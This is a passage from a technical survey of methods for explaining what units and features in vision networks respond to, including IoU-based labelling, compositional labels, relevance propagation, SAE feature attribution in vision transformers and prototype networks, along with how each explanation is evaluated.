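*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes the aim as approximating in words the function from input to activation, meaning which inputs activate the unit strongly and which don't. This doesn't cover how the network computes that function, so the shiny-metal detector imagined earlier could also be named "car". In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) give the example of a neuron whose top images show planes. Most photographs of planes also contain sky, so we can't tell from the images alone whether the neuron would activate without the sky. Marking the regions where the neuron is active helps somewhat, although in a transformer the activation map can peak somewhere other than the part of the image that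 caused the activation.

People can sort images correctly without knowing what a neuron responds to. In a common test, participants see some images that activate a neuron strongly and some that barely activate it, and decide which of two new images belongs with the first group. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) discusses a trial in which the weakly activating images make it obvious that the neuron isn't a corn detector. Participants can pick the right answer by grouping the pictures by subject, but the visual pattern the neuron responds to is still hard to describe.

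### Scoring a label by overlap

Network Dissection, a method that David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, replaced naming by eye with a calculation. It uses Broden, a dataset in which people have marked, pixel by pixel, where each image shows a given scene, object, part or colour. The method enlarges a unit's activation map to the size of the image and keeps only the places where the activation is among the top 0.5% for that unit over the whole dataset. It then compares these places with the marked pixels by intersection over union (IoU):

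$$\mathrm{IoU}(n, C) = \frac{|M_n \cap C|}{|M_n \cup C|}$$

$M_n$ is the set of pixels, across all images, where unit $n$'s activation is above its threshold, and $C$ is the set of pixels with the concept's label. The IoU is 1 if the two sets coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. The unit gets the label with the highest IoU, and Bau and colleagues counted it as a detector for that concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04, according to *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022).

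That cut-off is very low partly because of the threshold on activations, which a unit can exceed on only 0.5% of pixels. If a concept covers 5% of pixels, the unit's IoU for it can't be more than 0.5/5 = 0.10, even if every active pixel falls inside the concept. IoU is therefore more useful for comparing labels for one unit than as an absolute measure of how well a label fits.

### Labels joined by AND, OR and NOT

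One word is often too imprecise a description. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended the method to labels that combine several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are far too many such labels to test all of them, so the paper used a beam search. The search starts from the best single concepts, joins each one to every other concept in every permitted way, keeps the ten results with the highest IoU, and repeats until the labels reach a set length.

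They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, with 1,105 concepts to choose from. Mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for labels combining up to ten. Network Dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept label had an IoU of 0.17. It also included tennis courts, baseball fields and other sports grounds, but excluded football fields, so the unit apparently detects sports grounds in general.

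Mu and Andreas then read the labels of 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 31% of the units responded to at least some unrelated concepts, and that the other 88 units had learned something coherent. In 50 of these, the words in the label were also related, such as names for various towers. Ten were narrower versions of a labelled concept, for example "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". For the remaining 28, the images looked related even though the words didn't. One such unit had the label "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and its images showed vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search could only list objects that have them. A person had to look at the images to see that the unit responds to this motif.

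The model tended to be more accurate on images that activated units that the labels explained well (a correlation of 0.31). Mu and Andreas used the labels to design "copy-paste" images, in which they inserted patches meant to activate particular units. They could change the model's answers in predictable ways with these images.

### Composed labels and composed features

It is tempting to read a label like "car OR truck" as a list of what a unit is made from. An invented example shows why that is a mistake. Divide a set of images into equal cells, and suppose a unit is active in 100 of them. "Car" covers 150 cells, and 80 of those are active:

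$$\mathrm{IoU}(\text{car}) = \frac{80}{100 + 150 - 80} = \frac{80}{170} \approx 0.47$$

"Truck" covers 30 further cells, of which 15 are active:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(\text{car OR truck}) = \frac{95}{100 + 180 - 95} = \frac{95}{185} \approx 0.51$$

The search keeps the longer label because it better describes where the unit is active. But the added word contains no information about wheels or windows, and although the label is a composition, the network needn't have separate car and truck detectors that feed this unit.

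Adding labels for wheels and windows to the dataset wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose wheels cover 20 cells, all of them on cars and all of them active. "Wheel" then scores 20/100 = 0.20, far below "car", even if the unit can't respond without wheels. "Car OR wheel" covers the same cells as "car", so it also scores 0.47. "Wheel AND window" scores 0, because AND requires both labels on the same pixel, and no pixel is on both a wheel and a window. Mu and Andreas left relations such as ABOVE and BELOW for future work. Later researchers added relative position to the labels, but a label with "above" in it still describes where the unit is active.

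NOT has the same ambiguity. A blue detector may inhibit a unit labelled "water AND NOT blue", as colour detectors inhibit InceptionV1's black-and-white unit. Or the unit may respond to muddy brown and receive no signal from blue. These two kinds of unit would have similar masks and could get the same label.

### What weaker activations add

Network Dissection and the original logical labels both leave out 99.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues argue that this gives only a partial view, since their preliminary experiments suggested that networks use several ranges of activation in their decisions. They sorted each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for a label of up to three concepts for each range. To speed up the search, they estimated the highest IoU a label could have before computing its exact IoU. For the strongest activations,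 this cut the average number of labels that needed an exact IoU from 39,656 to 129 per unit, and the time from about an hour to under two minutes.

The weakest activations of a ResNet-18 were mostly uninformative. In 93% of the 128 units examined, the lowest activation range had a label such as "black OR blue OR grey", which fits nearly every image. The proportion dropped to 37% in the second-lowest range and to almost zero above that. Untrained networks get such labels in every range, so the search seems to produce them by default when activations don't follow any concept.

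In the middle ranges, La Rosa and colleagues found what they call progressive specialisation. Lower activations correspond to general things such as buildings or sky, which often surround the object that the highest activations pick out. One unit responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises. Other units have unrelated labels in different ranges, such as one with labels for windmills, closets and amusement parks. When the team counted a unit as coherent only if all five of its labels were related, about 85% of units failed, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found among the strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that both figures depend on subjective judgements.

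Top images can also be misleading about which parts a concept needs. The hypothetical dog-head detector from earlier needs any three of its four parts, but it outputs 1.5 for a dog with all four and only 0.5 for a dog with its mouth shut. If the dataset has enough panting dogs, every top image will show a tongue and the dogs with closed mouths will rank lower, so someone who sees only the top images might well conclude that the tongue is necessary.

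For one measure, La Rosa and colleagues changed the image by hiding everything except the region a label covers, then compared the unit's activations with those for the full image. The cosine similarity averaged 0.58 for the highest activation range. So the labelled region often isn't enough to reproduce the original response, either because the unit depends on something outside that region or because the hiding itself changes the response.

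### How good the best label is

A beam search can miss the best label because it never returns to a combination it has dropped. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best label. For each partial label, the algorithm calculates the highest and lowest IoU it could reach as more concepts are added. If the highest value for one partial label is below the lowest value for another, the algorithm discards the first and every label that could be built from it. It calculates these bounds by counting how many of a concept's pixels fall inside and outside the unit's mask. The count is exact for pixels with only one label and a range for pixels with several.

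They compared the results with beam search on three convolutional networks, using the top 0.5% of activations and a dataset whose 1,198 concepts often overlap. The IoU columns cover only the units that the two methods labeled differently.

| Network | Units for which beam search missed the optimal label | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, optimal label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
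| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The optimal search took about 96 minutes per unit on the ResNet, slightly less than the original beam search, while faster beam searches took about two minutes. The optimal search's improvement in IoU is tiny, so poor searching is not the main reason that labels of this form overlap so little with what units respond to.

Switching from beam search to optimal search can change a label's meaning more than its score. For one unit, beam search gave "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal search gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", with the same IoU. The first label suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has no images of a ball pit in a dining room to support this.

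### Labelling without hand-drawn masks

A larger limitation is that the explanations can only use concepts that people have marked in the dataset. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let the user supply any list of words and have a segmentation model mark where each one appears. They tested this on a network trained to tell bird species apart. When they probed the same network with an existing dataset of labelled scenes, some units got labels such as "pool table". In a study with 100 participants, the labels from those scenes scored 1.51 out of 5 for relevance, and the labels from the new method scored 4.30. A third method, limited to the everyday categories of another dataset, scored higher than the new one for alignment with the active regions (3.83 against 3.32). La Rosa and Gilpin attribute this partly to the label "bird", which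 is hard for a non-expert to mark as wrong.

Whether a label names a whole or a part can depend on the list of words available. One unit in the bird network was labelled with species and colours when the list contained those, and with body parts when it contained body parts. The paper concludes that the unit recognises both, but the masks show only that the unit is active on those parts of those birds. It could be active on a bird's head because of the beak or because of the pattern of the whole bird.

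CLIP-Dissect, which Dorszewski and colleagues used to compare layers of transformers, labels units without masks. CLIP scores how well each word on a list fits each image, and the method records the unit's average activation over each image. It then chooses the word whose scores best match those activations, with a penalty for words that would fit almost any image. Averaging discards location, so a unit for cars could presumably be labeled "road" if cars and roads nearly always appear together.

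CLIP-Dissect is appealing because it is fast. Oikarinen and Weng used it to label every neuron in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes, choosing from 20,000 words. They judged the descriptions a good match for 65.5% of 500 random neurons. For output neurons, the correct label is the class name. CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58% of the 267 output neurons it could be tested on, compared with 44% for Network Dissection.

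Explaining a feature by the images and regions where it is active doesn't require any idea of what the feature is made from, which helps when a model has thousands of features. Looking at images also makes it easy to discover that a feature responds to unrelated things. Hamblin and colleagues could test whether terriers and metal cylinders activate a feature by different routes only because they already knew that it responds to both.

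### Testing a description

Free-text descriptions are harder to score than masks, because there may be no dataset with examples of "a nursery with soft lighting". *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) solves this by generating examples from the description with a text-to-image model. It then compares the neuron's activations on these images with its activations on ordinary control photographs. One of its two scores, AUC, is the probability that a generated image activates the neuron more than a control photograph does, so chance gives 0.5. The other, MAD, is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

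For output neurons with known classes, correct descriptions had an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random ones had an AUC between 0.44 and 0.49. Kopf and colleagues then tested three labelling methods on the second-to-last layer of six networks. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which picks from a dataset's own labels, scored between 0.73 and 0.96. MILAN, which is trained on captions that people wrote for top images, scored between 0.44 and 0.65. All the methods did worse in early layers. CoSy uses image generators, which often do poorly on prompts such as "white areas", so it may underrate descriptions of colours and textures more than descriptions of objects.

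Oikarinen and colleagues later examined the scores themselves. Suppose a unit is active on pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Every image that activates the unit shows an animal, so a check on top images alone would give "animal" a perfect score, the same as "pet". The opposite check, whether every image that fits the description activates the unit, gives "dog" a perfect score. IoU gives 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog" and 0.5 to "animal".

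They turned this into two tests for any score. One removes half of a correct concept's labels at random, and the other adds as many wrong labels as there are right ones. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five of 18 scores passed: IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC. A score that checks only whether top images fit the description failed completely when there were extra labels. Both CoSy scores failed when labels were missing, which means they can favour descriptions that are too narrow. For example, "dog" could score well under CoSy as the description of a feature that responds to both dogs and cars. CoSy can therefore hide such mixtures, which top images are good at revealing.

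CoSy is still used, for example in *LINE* (2026), which has a language model revise a neuron's description over several rounds. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) instead gives a language model captions of image patches and a feature's activation on each patch. The model writes an explanation, and a language model then tries to predict activations from it. This method can only find properties that appear in the captions, and a caption such as "a close-up of a green, grassy field" leaves out most of the texture.

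A description can score well on any of these tests and still fit both the car detector and the detector for shiny metal above a grey road, unless some test images contain a car or shiny metal above a grey road but not both. Such images are easy to obtain with an image generator. A researcher could generate rusty cars on grass and steel sculptures beside a road, then compare the activations, but would have to think of the rival explanation first.

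## Explaining a concept by the parts of the image that cause it

Backward tracing takes one activation in one image and divides it among the earlier features that produced it, then among the pixels or patches. If a car detector's activation traces back largely to a stretch of asphalt, the researcher can see that the detector may be responding to roads rather than cars, without having to guess this beforehand.

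### Dividing an activation among its inputs

Backward tracing of concepts largely began with Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) introduced in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. It extends an older attribution method, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which divides a unit's score among the unit's inputs in proportion to what each one contributed. If an earlier unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a weight $w_{ij}$ to a later unit $j$, its contribution is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and the contributions to $j$ add up to $z_j$. When $j$ has relevance $R_j$, unit $i$ receives

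$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

Unit $i$ sums what it receives from all later units, and the same rule then divides that sum among its inputs. The total stays constant from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the starting score.

In the invented car detector, wheels below contribute 1.0 and windows above contribute 0.8, so they receive relevance in that ratio. The ratio is the same whether the detector's threshold is 1.2, which makes both parts necessary, or 0.5, which makes either one enough. Relevance therefore shows how much each part contributed, but we have to remove a part to find out whether the detector would still fire without it.

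### A separate heatmap for each concept

Ordinary LRP produces one heatmap per prediction, with the contributions of all concepts on top of each other. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the heatmap highlights the head, and especially the black eye and a red stripe. It doesn't reveal whether the network used the stripe's colour or its shape, or how much the feathers mattered. CRP separates the contributions by adding one operation:

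1. Run the image through the network and record every activation.
2. Take the score for a class, such as "dog", as the starting relevance, and pass it back to a layer that contains the concept of interest, such as a channel for fur.
3. Set the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero.
4. Pass the rest down to the pixels, which gives a heatmap for fur alone.
5. Add up that heatmap to get fur's total contribution to "dog".

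In symbols, step 3 changes the LRP rule to

$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid \theta \cup \theta_l) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \sum_{c \in \theta_l} \delta_{jc}\, R_j(x \mid \theta)$$

where $x$ is the image, $\theta$ holds the conditions already set (here, "dog"), and $\theta_l$ lists the chosen channels in layer $l$. The term $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to channel $c$ and 0 otherwise, so it works as a switch.

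For the flicker, the most relevant concept was a dotted texture on the bird's body, which was hard to tell from the single heatmap. Channels for "red spot" and "black eyes" accounted for the head's relevance. The red-spot channel was also the second most relevant in the tail, where the bird has a little red. People named these concepts after looking at example images for each channel, so the names are as subjective as those in the previous section.

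The same bookkeeping can split a concept into lower-level ones. Suppose channel $j$ is the concept and channel $i$ is in the layer below. Adding up everything that passes from $j$ to $i$, over all positions in both layers, gives the share of $j$'s relevance that depends on $i$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_{u,v}\sum_{p,q} R_{(u,v,i)\leftarrow(p,q,j)}$$

Here $(p,q)$ is a position in the upper layer and $(u,v)$ a position in the lower one. The method ranks the lower channels by this share, keeps the top few, and repeats this for each. Every step can also continue down to the pixels, so each lower-level concept gets its own heatmap.

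Achtibat and colleagues applied this to channel 102 in a late layer of VGG-16, a convolutional network. They named the channel "animal on branch" and traced it in a picture of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird. Over the two layers below, its relevance went to channels for horizontal wood and for something brown and knobby, which account for the branch, and to channels for colourful feathers and colourful threads, which account for the animal's plumage. Other paths, such as one through fur instead of feathers, could presumably activate the same channel, but a graph of one image doesn't include them.

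### What relevance adds to activation

The relevance in such a graph starts from a class score, so it measures which parts of a concept matter for that class. Channels that are active in the same place can have different roles. In another VGG-16, four channels all responded to buttons and keys, and their activation maps for the same picture looked so alike that the channels could have been mistaken for duplicates from the maps alone. For a picture of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, while a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were roughly reversed.

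Achtibat and colleagues also choose example images by relevance instead of activation. A group of channels seemed to detect white strokes, judging by the images that activated them most. The most relevant images showed that the network mostly used these channels to detect white writing, because many ImageNet photographs have a faint watermark. One of the channels helped the network recognise safes, whistles, mops and can openers by the watermarks on their photographs, but it also helped by detecting a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. The channel's contribution to an answer depends on the class, even though what activates it stays the same.

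The watermark case also shows that a component can have high relevance and still be dispensable, which is why relevance needs to be checked by ablation. The team set the 20 most relevant watermark channels to zero, one after another, while the network classified a picture of a safe. The network's confidence changed, but the channels weren't decisive for the correct answer, because the network could recognise the safe by other features.

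These explanations do seem to help people. In a study with 25 participants per method, one network had learned to rely on a black border around the image and another hadn't, and participants had to judge from an explanation whether the border mattered. With CRP, they were right in 89% of the cases where it did and 73% of those where it didn't. With Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, they were right in 75% and 53%, and guessing would give 50%. However, participants rated CRP the least clear of the five methods. The task only tested whether people could spot one known influence, so it didn't evaluate the graphs that split a concept into parts.

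### When the active patch isn't the cause

In a vision transformer, tracing is more urgent, because attention can activate a feature at a patch far from the thing that caused it. Han and colleagues call their answer to this Causal Feature Explanation. They trained an SAE on every layer of the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, using 500 million patches from ImageNet for each layer. (These were Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside a larger one.) For a chosen feature $k$ in an image $I$, the method takes the feature's activation $z_k$ as its starting point and passes relevance back through the SAE's encoder, then through the transformer to the input patches. The result is a score for every patch $p$:

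$$\mathrm{ERF}_k(I) = \{(p,\; A(p \mid z_k, I)) : p \in I\}$$

$A$ is the attribution. ERF stands for effective receptive field, Luo and colleagues' term for the pixels with real influence on a neuron in a convolutional network. Their ERF was a fixed shape around the neuron's position, but here it differs for every feature and every image and can be anywhere in the image.

Han and colleagues' fullest example is a feature they named "despair". In one picture, it is most active at a patch of bare floor in the background, but the attribution points to spilled pills elsewhere. The team reports that the feature is active only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face. They describe a second feature, which appears to detect open mouths, as a "roaring face" that also needs the eyes and nose, because its effective receptive field includes them. The activation map alone would not have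 revealed the components of either composite concept, and for "despair" it would have been misleading.

To test the attributions, the team ran insertion tests with patches ordered either by attribution or by the feature's activation at each patch. The attribution order restored the activation much faster across the layers. It was modestly better even for features that activate on the patches showing what they represent. AttnLRP, a version of LRP adapted to attention, performed best of the four attribution methods compared.

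The team also looked for what they call non-local features, whose most active patches didn't match their effective receptive field. They checked the first 100 features in each layer by hand. They found few non-local features before layer 9, and all were active only at the class token, which doesn't correspond to any location in the image. The share of non-local features rose steeply in later layers and peaked at about 14% in layer 22, where examples included "knight in armour" and "three".

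That percentage is rough. Even if the 100 features were a random sample, 14 out of 100 would be compatible with a true share of about 8% to 22%. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because the first features in a Matryoshka SAE usually have to give a passable reconstruction without the others, so they tend to be the most general. And judging whether a map matches is subjective, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, most of the features examined at this depth were still active near their cause, so the activation map is often right, but a researcher can't know in which cases without tracing.

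### What insertion can't settle

An insertion test measures whether some patches are enough to restore a feature's activation, not whether they are necessary for it. If a feature responds to wheels and a photograph shows two, inserting either one restores the activation at once, so an explanation that names only the front wheel gets an excellent score. But painting over the front wheel would not change the activation, because the rear one is still there.

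The area under the curve also doesn't show how parts combine. If a feature needs both pills and a frown, its activation should stay near zero until both are present and then jump. If either part contributes by itself, the activation should rise in two steps, but the area under the two curves can be the same. Showing that the despair feature depends on the combination would require measuring its activation for pills without a frown and for a frown without pills, and Han and colleagues report neither. The evidence that the roaring face needs eyes and a nose also comes from attribution rather than from covering them up.

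The blank canvas is another problem, because a few patches on an empty background look unlike anything the model saw in training, and the edges of the patches are themselves strong visual patterns. A feature may respond to such an image for reasons that don't apply to the photograph, or fail to respond because attention spreads differently over blank patches. Comparing the two orderings is fairer than using either curve alone, since both use the same kind of canvas, but the canvas still affects how well the result carries over to real images.

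Removal tests have the reverse weakness, because a part may look unnecessary when another part can replace it. A good explanation should therefore do well on both kinds of test. The two can give very different results. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) compared concept-discovery methods on photographs of the retina and found that four methods all had an insertion score of 0.98, while their deletion scores ranged from 0.455 to 0.954.

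### Deleting patches when the class token has the answer

Akash and colleagues propose a method called Language-Anchored Decomposition, which explains a class by named concepts. For each class, a language model lists 25 visual attributes, such as "pointy ears" or "whiskers" for a cat. CLIP then estimates where in each image these attributes are, by scoring copies of the image with a small red circle drawn at different places. The scores form a matrix $S$ with one row per place and one column per attribute. The method keeps $S$ fixed and learns a direction in the classifier's activations for each attribute:

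$$\min_{W \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \bar{A} - S W^\top \rVert_F^2$$

$\bar{A}$ contains the classifier's activation vectors, one row per place, and each column of $W$ is the direction for one attribute. The classifier doesn't change. One test inserts the most important concepts into the activations and measures how much of the classifier's performance returns. A second test deletes them and measures how much performance is lost. Higher scores are better on both tests.

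| Network and images | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet34, everyday objects | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| ResNet34, with learned scores in place of CLIP's | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| DenseNet-121, retinas | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXt-Small, skin lesions | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| ViT-B/16, everyday objects | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The first four rows are convolutional networks. Deletion had a weaker effect for skin lesions because the concepts fell mostly on the lesion's edge and the surrounding skin. Deleting those concepts left the texture in the middle, which the classifier also relied on.

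In the vision transformer, deleting the concepts had almost no effect, and Akash and colleagues warn against comparing that score with the others. They decomposed and edited the patch tokens just before the last block, then ran that block. But the classifier predicts from the class token, which they left unedited and which had already taken in information from the patches in earlier blocks. Erasing a wheel from the patch tokens this late therefore leaves a copy in the class token, whereas erasing it from the photograph removes it before attention can spread it.

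The same fact undermines the insertion score of 0.98. If the untouched class token already contains the answer, the model will presumably get it right with few or no patch concepts, so a high score isn't evidence that the inserted concepts matter. We can't learn much from either score about which parts of the image this transformer uses.

The concept maps give a further reason for doubt. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the map for "cold blooded" for a crocodile highlighted rock and water. Maps for colours and textures, such as "yellow peel" for a banana, were better. Akash and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind need to be reworked for transformers to fit the way information reaches the class token.

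The way transformers are trained partly explains why late patch tokens are hard to read. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* that most training methods, including CLIP's, apply their loss only to the class token. In the last block, changes to a patch token after the attention step can't affect the class token, so this loss doesn't train those changes to describe the token's own patch. They also cite earlier work which found that large models reuse some patch tokens to store information about the whole image, and that these tokens lose local content. Giving the two kinds of token separate weights in some layers made the patch tokens better at marking out objects, by up to 2.2 points on a standard measure of overlap.

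### What each patch adds to the class token

The route into the class token is easier to take apart than it may seem, because attention is a weighted sum. In one block, leaving out constant terms, the class token $x_0$ changes as follows:

$$x_0^{\text{new}} = x_0 + u_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i + m$$

Each $u_i$ is what attention adds from patch token $i$, $u_0$ is what it adds from the class token itself, and $m$ is the output of the MLP. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceCLIP*, isolate the patch terms and translate them into the space where CLIP compares images with text:

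$$C_i = W_{\text{proj}} \sum_{h} A_{0i}^{h}\, W_{OV}^{h}\, \mathrm{LN}(x_i)$$

For each head $h$, the weight $A_{0i}^h$ is the share of the class token's attention that goes to patch $i$. The matrix $W_{OV}^h$ turns the patch token into what the head passes on, LN is a rescaling step, and $W_{\text{proj}}$ is CLIP's final projection. Comparing $C_i$ with the text "car" measures how much patch $i$ moves the image's summary towards "car".

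Liu and colleagues tested this on photographs with a labelled box around each object. They averaged the vectors inside each box and checked whether the closest category name was correct. They also checked whether the patch that best matched the object's name was inside the box. The table gives results for the last block of a CLIP model with 16-pixel patches.

| Vectors compared with text | Right category | Best patch inside the box |
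|---|---|---|
| Patch tokens entering the block | 5.2% | 15.7% |
| Attention output for each patch | 35.7% | 48.9% |
| The same, added to the patch tokens | 15.1% | 19.2% |
| Patch tokens leaving the block | 11.3% | 19.9% |
| Contributions to the class token | 43.1% | 65.7% |

The final patch tokens are a poor guide to what appears at each location in the image. The block computes useful local information, but most of it becomes hard to read once the block adds the attention output to the token's older contents. The contributions to the class token avoid this mixing. They worked better near the end of the network than in earlier blocks, and four blocks from the end they gave the right category for only 7.9% of boxes.

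However, the sum of the $C_i$ is an incomplete explanation. It covers only one block, so it omits $x_0$, which contains everything the class token collected in earlier blocks. It also omits $u_0$ and the MLP. Suppose a car feature at the class token gets 5.0 before its threshold: 3.5 from what the token already held, 1.0 from the patches in the last block, and 0.5 from the rest. A map of the patch contributions would account for a fifth of the total. The map could sharply highlight the car even if most of the evidence had arrived in earlier blocks, perhaps from the road. Liu and colleagues mention a fuller decomposition by Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, which divides CLIP's image summary among layers, heads and patches.

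A patch's term also reflects more than that patch's pixels, because late patch tokens contain information from other patches. AttnLRP traces that information back to the input patches it came from, while the decomposition stops at the token.

Both of Liu and colleagues' tests check whether the map agrees with a human box. That standard suits their purpose, which is to mark out objects in images without further training, but it can be the wrong one for an explanation. If a model recognises waterbirds partly by the water, a faithful map should extend beyond the bird, which would lower its score. Liu and colleagues don't remove a patch's contribution to see whether the image summary changes.

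### Networks that decide by comparing parts

All these methods reconstruct the parts of a concept after training. Another approach is to build a network that has to decide by parts. The model for this is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues published in 2019. It learns a set of prototypes, each a vector that stands for one part typical of a class, such as the beak of a certain bird. For a new image it compares every prototype with every place in its last convolutional layer. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) gives the similarity between the vector $z_l$ at one place and the prototype $p_j$ as

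$$\mathrm{sim}(z_l, p_j) = \log\left(\frac{d_{l,j}^2 + 1}{d_{l,j}^2 + \epsilon}\right)$$

where $d_{l,j}$ is the distance between the two vectors and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, an exact match scores about 9.2, while a squared distance of 0.1 gives 2.4 and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7. The network keeps only the highest similarity for each prototype, and a final layer adds these up with a weight for each class.

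During training, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a real training image. Each classification can then be explained by pairing parts of the new image with similar parts of known birds. The class score is a weighted sum of the similarities, so anyone can check the last step. In this sense, the prototypes are components of the class by construction, and attribution isn't needed to find them.

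The weak point is how the network shows the part. It enlarges the similarity map to the size of the image and draws the smallest box around the top 10% of the map. But it computes the similarities in a late layer, where each location's receptive field extends well beyond the box. Pixels outside the box can therefore affect the score, although a viewer would naturally assume that the pixels inside produced it.

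In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how much a prototype's activation depends on pixels outside its box. For each test image in a dataset of 200 bird species, they took the most active prototype and changed only pixels outside its box, in 40 small steps chosen to lower the prototype's activation. If the box contained the cause, the activation would stay the same. They recorded how far the activation fell, how much the box moved (one minus the IoU of the old and new boxes), and how many prototypes of other classes overtook the original one. They also compared the network's accuracy before and after the changes.

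ProtoQuant, a more recent prototype network, was developed partly in response to this benchmark. The table shows the results that Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) report in *ProtoQuant* for their network and several others. The first four rows are convolutional networks and the rest are vision transformers.

| Network | Fall in activation | Movement of the box | Prototypes that overtook it | Accuracy before and after |
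|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 2.9 | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 4.5 | 80.8%, 76.0% |
| ProtoQuant | 6.8% | 11.7% | 0.3 | 87.9%, 86.2% |
| InfoDisent | 0.1% | 0.4% | 13.7 | 83.7%, 67.2% |
| ProtoViT | 2.9% | 21.7% | 1.3 | 85.4%, 82.8% |
| ProtoQuant | 0.1% | 20.3% | 0.2 | 85.2%, 84.9% |

In ProtoPNet, changes made only outside the displayed part reduce its activation by almost a quarter and lower the network's accuracy by eight points, so the displayed part can't be the whole cause of its score. The test doesn't show how much the surroundings contribute in an ordinary photograph, because it searches for the most harmful changes, which rarely occur by chance.

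Sacha and colleagues also proposed a remedy. During training, the network processes each image a second time with everything outside the box hidden, and the loss penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. Combined with random masking of the training images, this made all four networks they tried more stable, although the second pass increased training time by about 40%. ProtoPNet and TesNet also did better with VGG16 as the underlying network, probably because its receptive field is narrower.

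ProtoQuant leaves the underlying network unchanged and learns a fixed list of typical vectors from its activations. It then compares the vector at each location with every entry on the list. In its transformer version, the activation hardly changes under the test, but the box still shifts by 20%. Janusz and colleagues attribute the shift to how prototype networks draw the box. InfoDisent shows the opposite pattern. Its top prototype stays in place, but so many others come to rank above it that accuracy falls by 16 points. Checking only one displayed part would have missed this drop.

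Every patch token in a transformer depends on the whole image, so a score that stays stable under small changes to the rest of the bird might still drop sharply if the rest of the bird were removed. The benchmark makes only small changes and doesn't test removal.

Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on prototype networks in *This looks like what?* and still listed spatial misalignment among the open problems. Another open problem is that a match doesn't show what the two parts have in common. A box around a red wing could match because of the wing's colour, shape or texture, and a rectangular crop usually contains several of these. In one of their examples, a network gave similarity scores of 0.96 to 0.99 to pairs of bird parts that people may find quite different. A prototype network can therefore show exactly how much each part counted without making clear what that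 part is.

Newer designs tie each score more closely to a place in the image, but they still don't show which pixels produced it. In *OPAL* (2026), the prototypes compete at every place in the last convolutional layer, so that one place can't fully support several of them, and each prototype's score comes from a single place. The paper calls the corresponding image patch the "exact evidence" for the score. The vector at that place determines the score, but the vector itself depends on pixels from all over its receptive field, as in ProtoPNet. Finding those pixels requires backward tracing, and Sacha and colleagues point to an existing tool that applies relevance propagation to prototypes.

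## Which parts are distinctive of a concept

Tracing may show that a car detector depends on wheels, windows and a low roofline. A truck detector probably depends on wheels and windows too, so we have to compare cars with something else to find out what makes the first detector specific to cars.

### Four properties of a part

A motif can have any of four properties in relation to a concept:

- It is frequent if most images of the concept contain it.
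- It is necessary if the feature doesn't respond without it.
- It is sufficient if the feature responds to it alone.
- It is distinctive if it is common in images of the concept and rare in the images we compare them with.

Wheels and asphalt are both frequent in photographs of cars. Counting motifs in photographs is enough to measure frequency and distinctiveness. It can't show whether wheels are necessary, as they were for the invented car detector with the high threshold, or sufficient, as they were with the low one, because the photographs are the same in both cases. Testing this requires an intervention such as ablation.

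A distinctive component must set the concept's images apart, and the model must use it. A maker's badge that identifies a car beyond doubt would not qualify if the detector did not use it.

### Distinctiveness, coverage and the contrast set

The distinctiveness of a motif $m$ for a concept $c$, compared with a contrast set of images $r$, is

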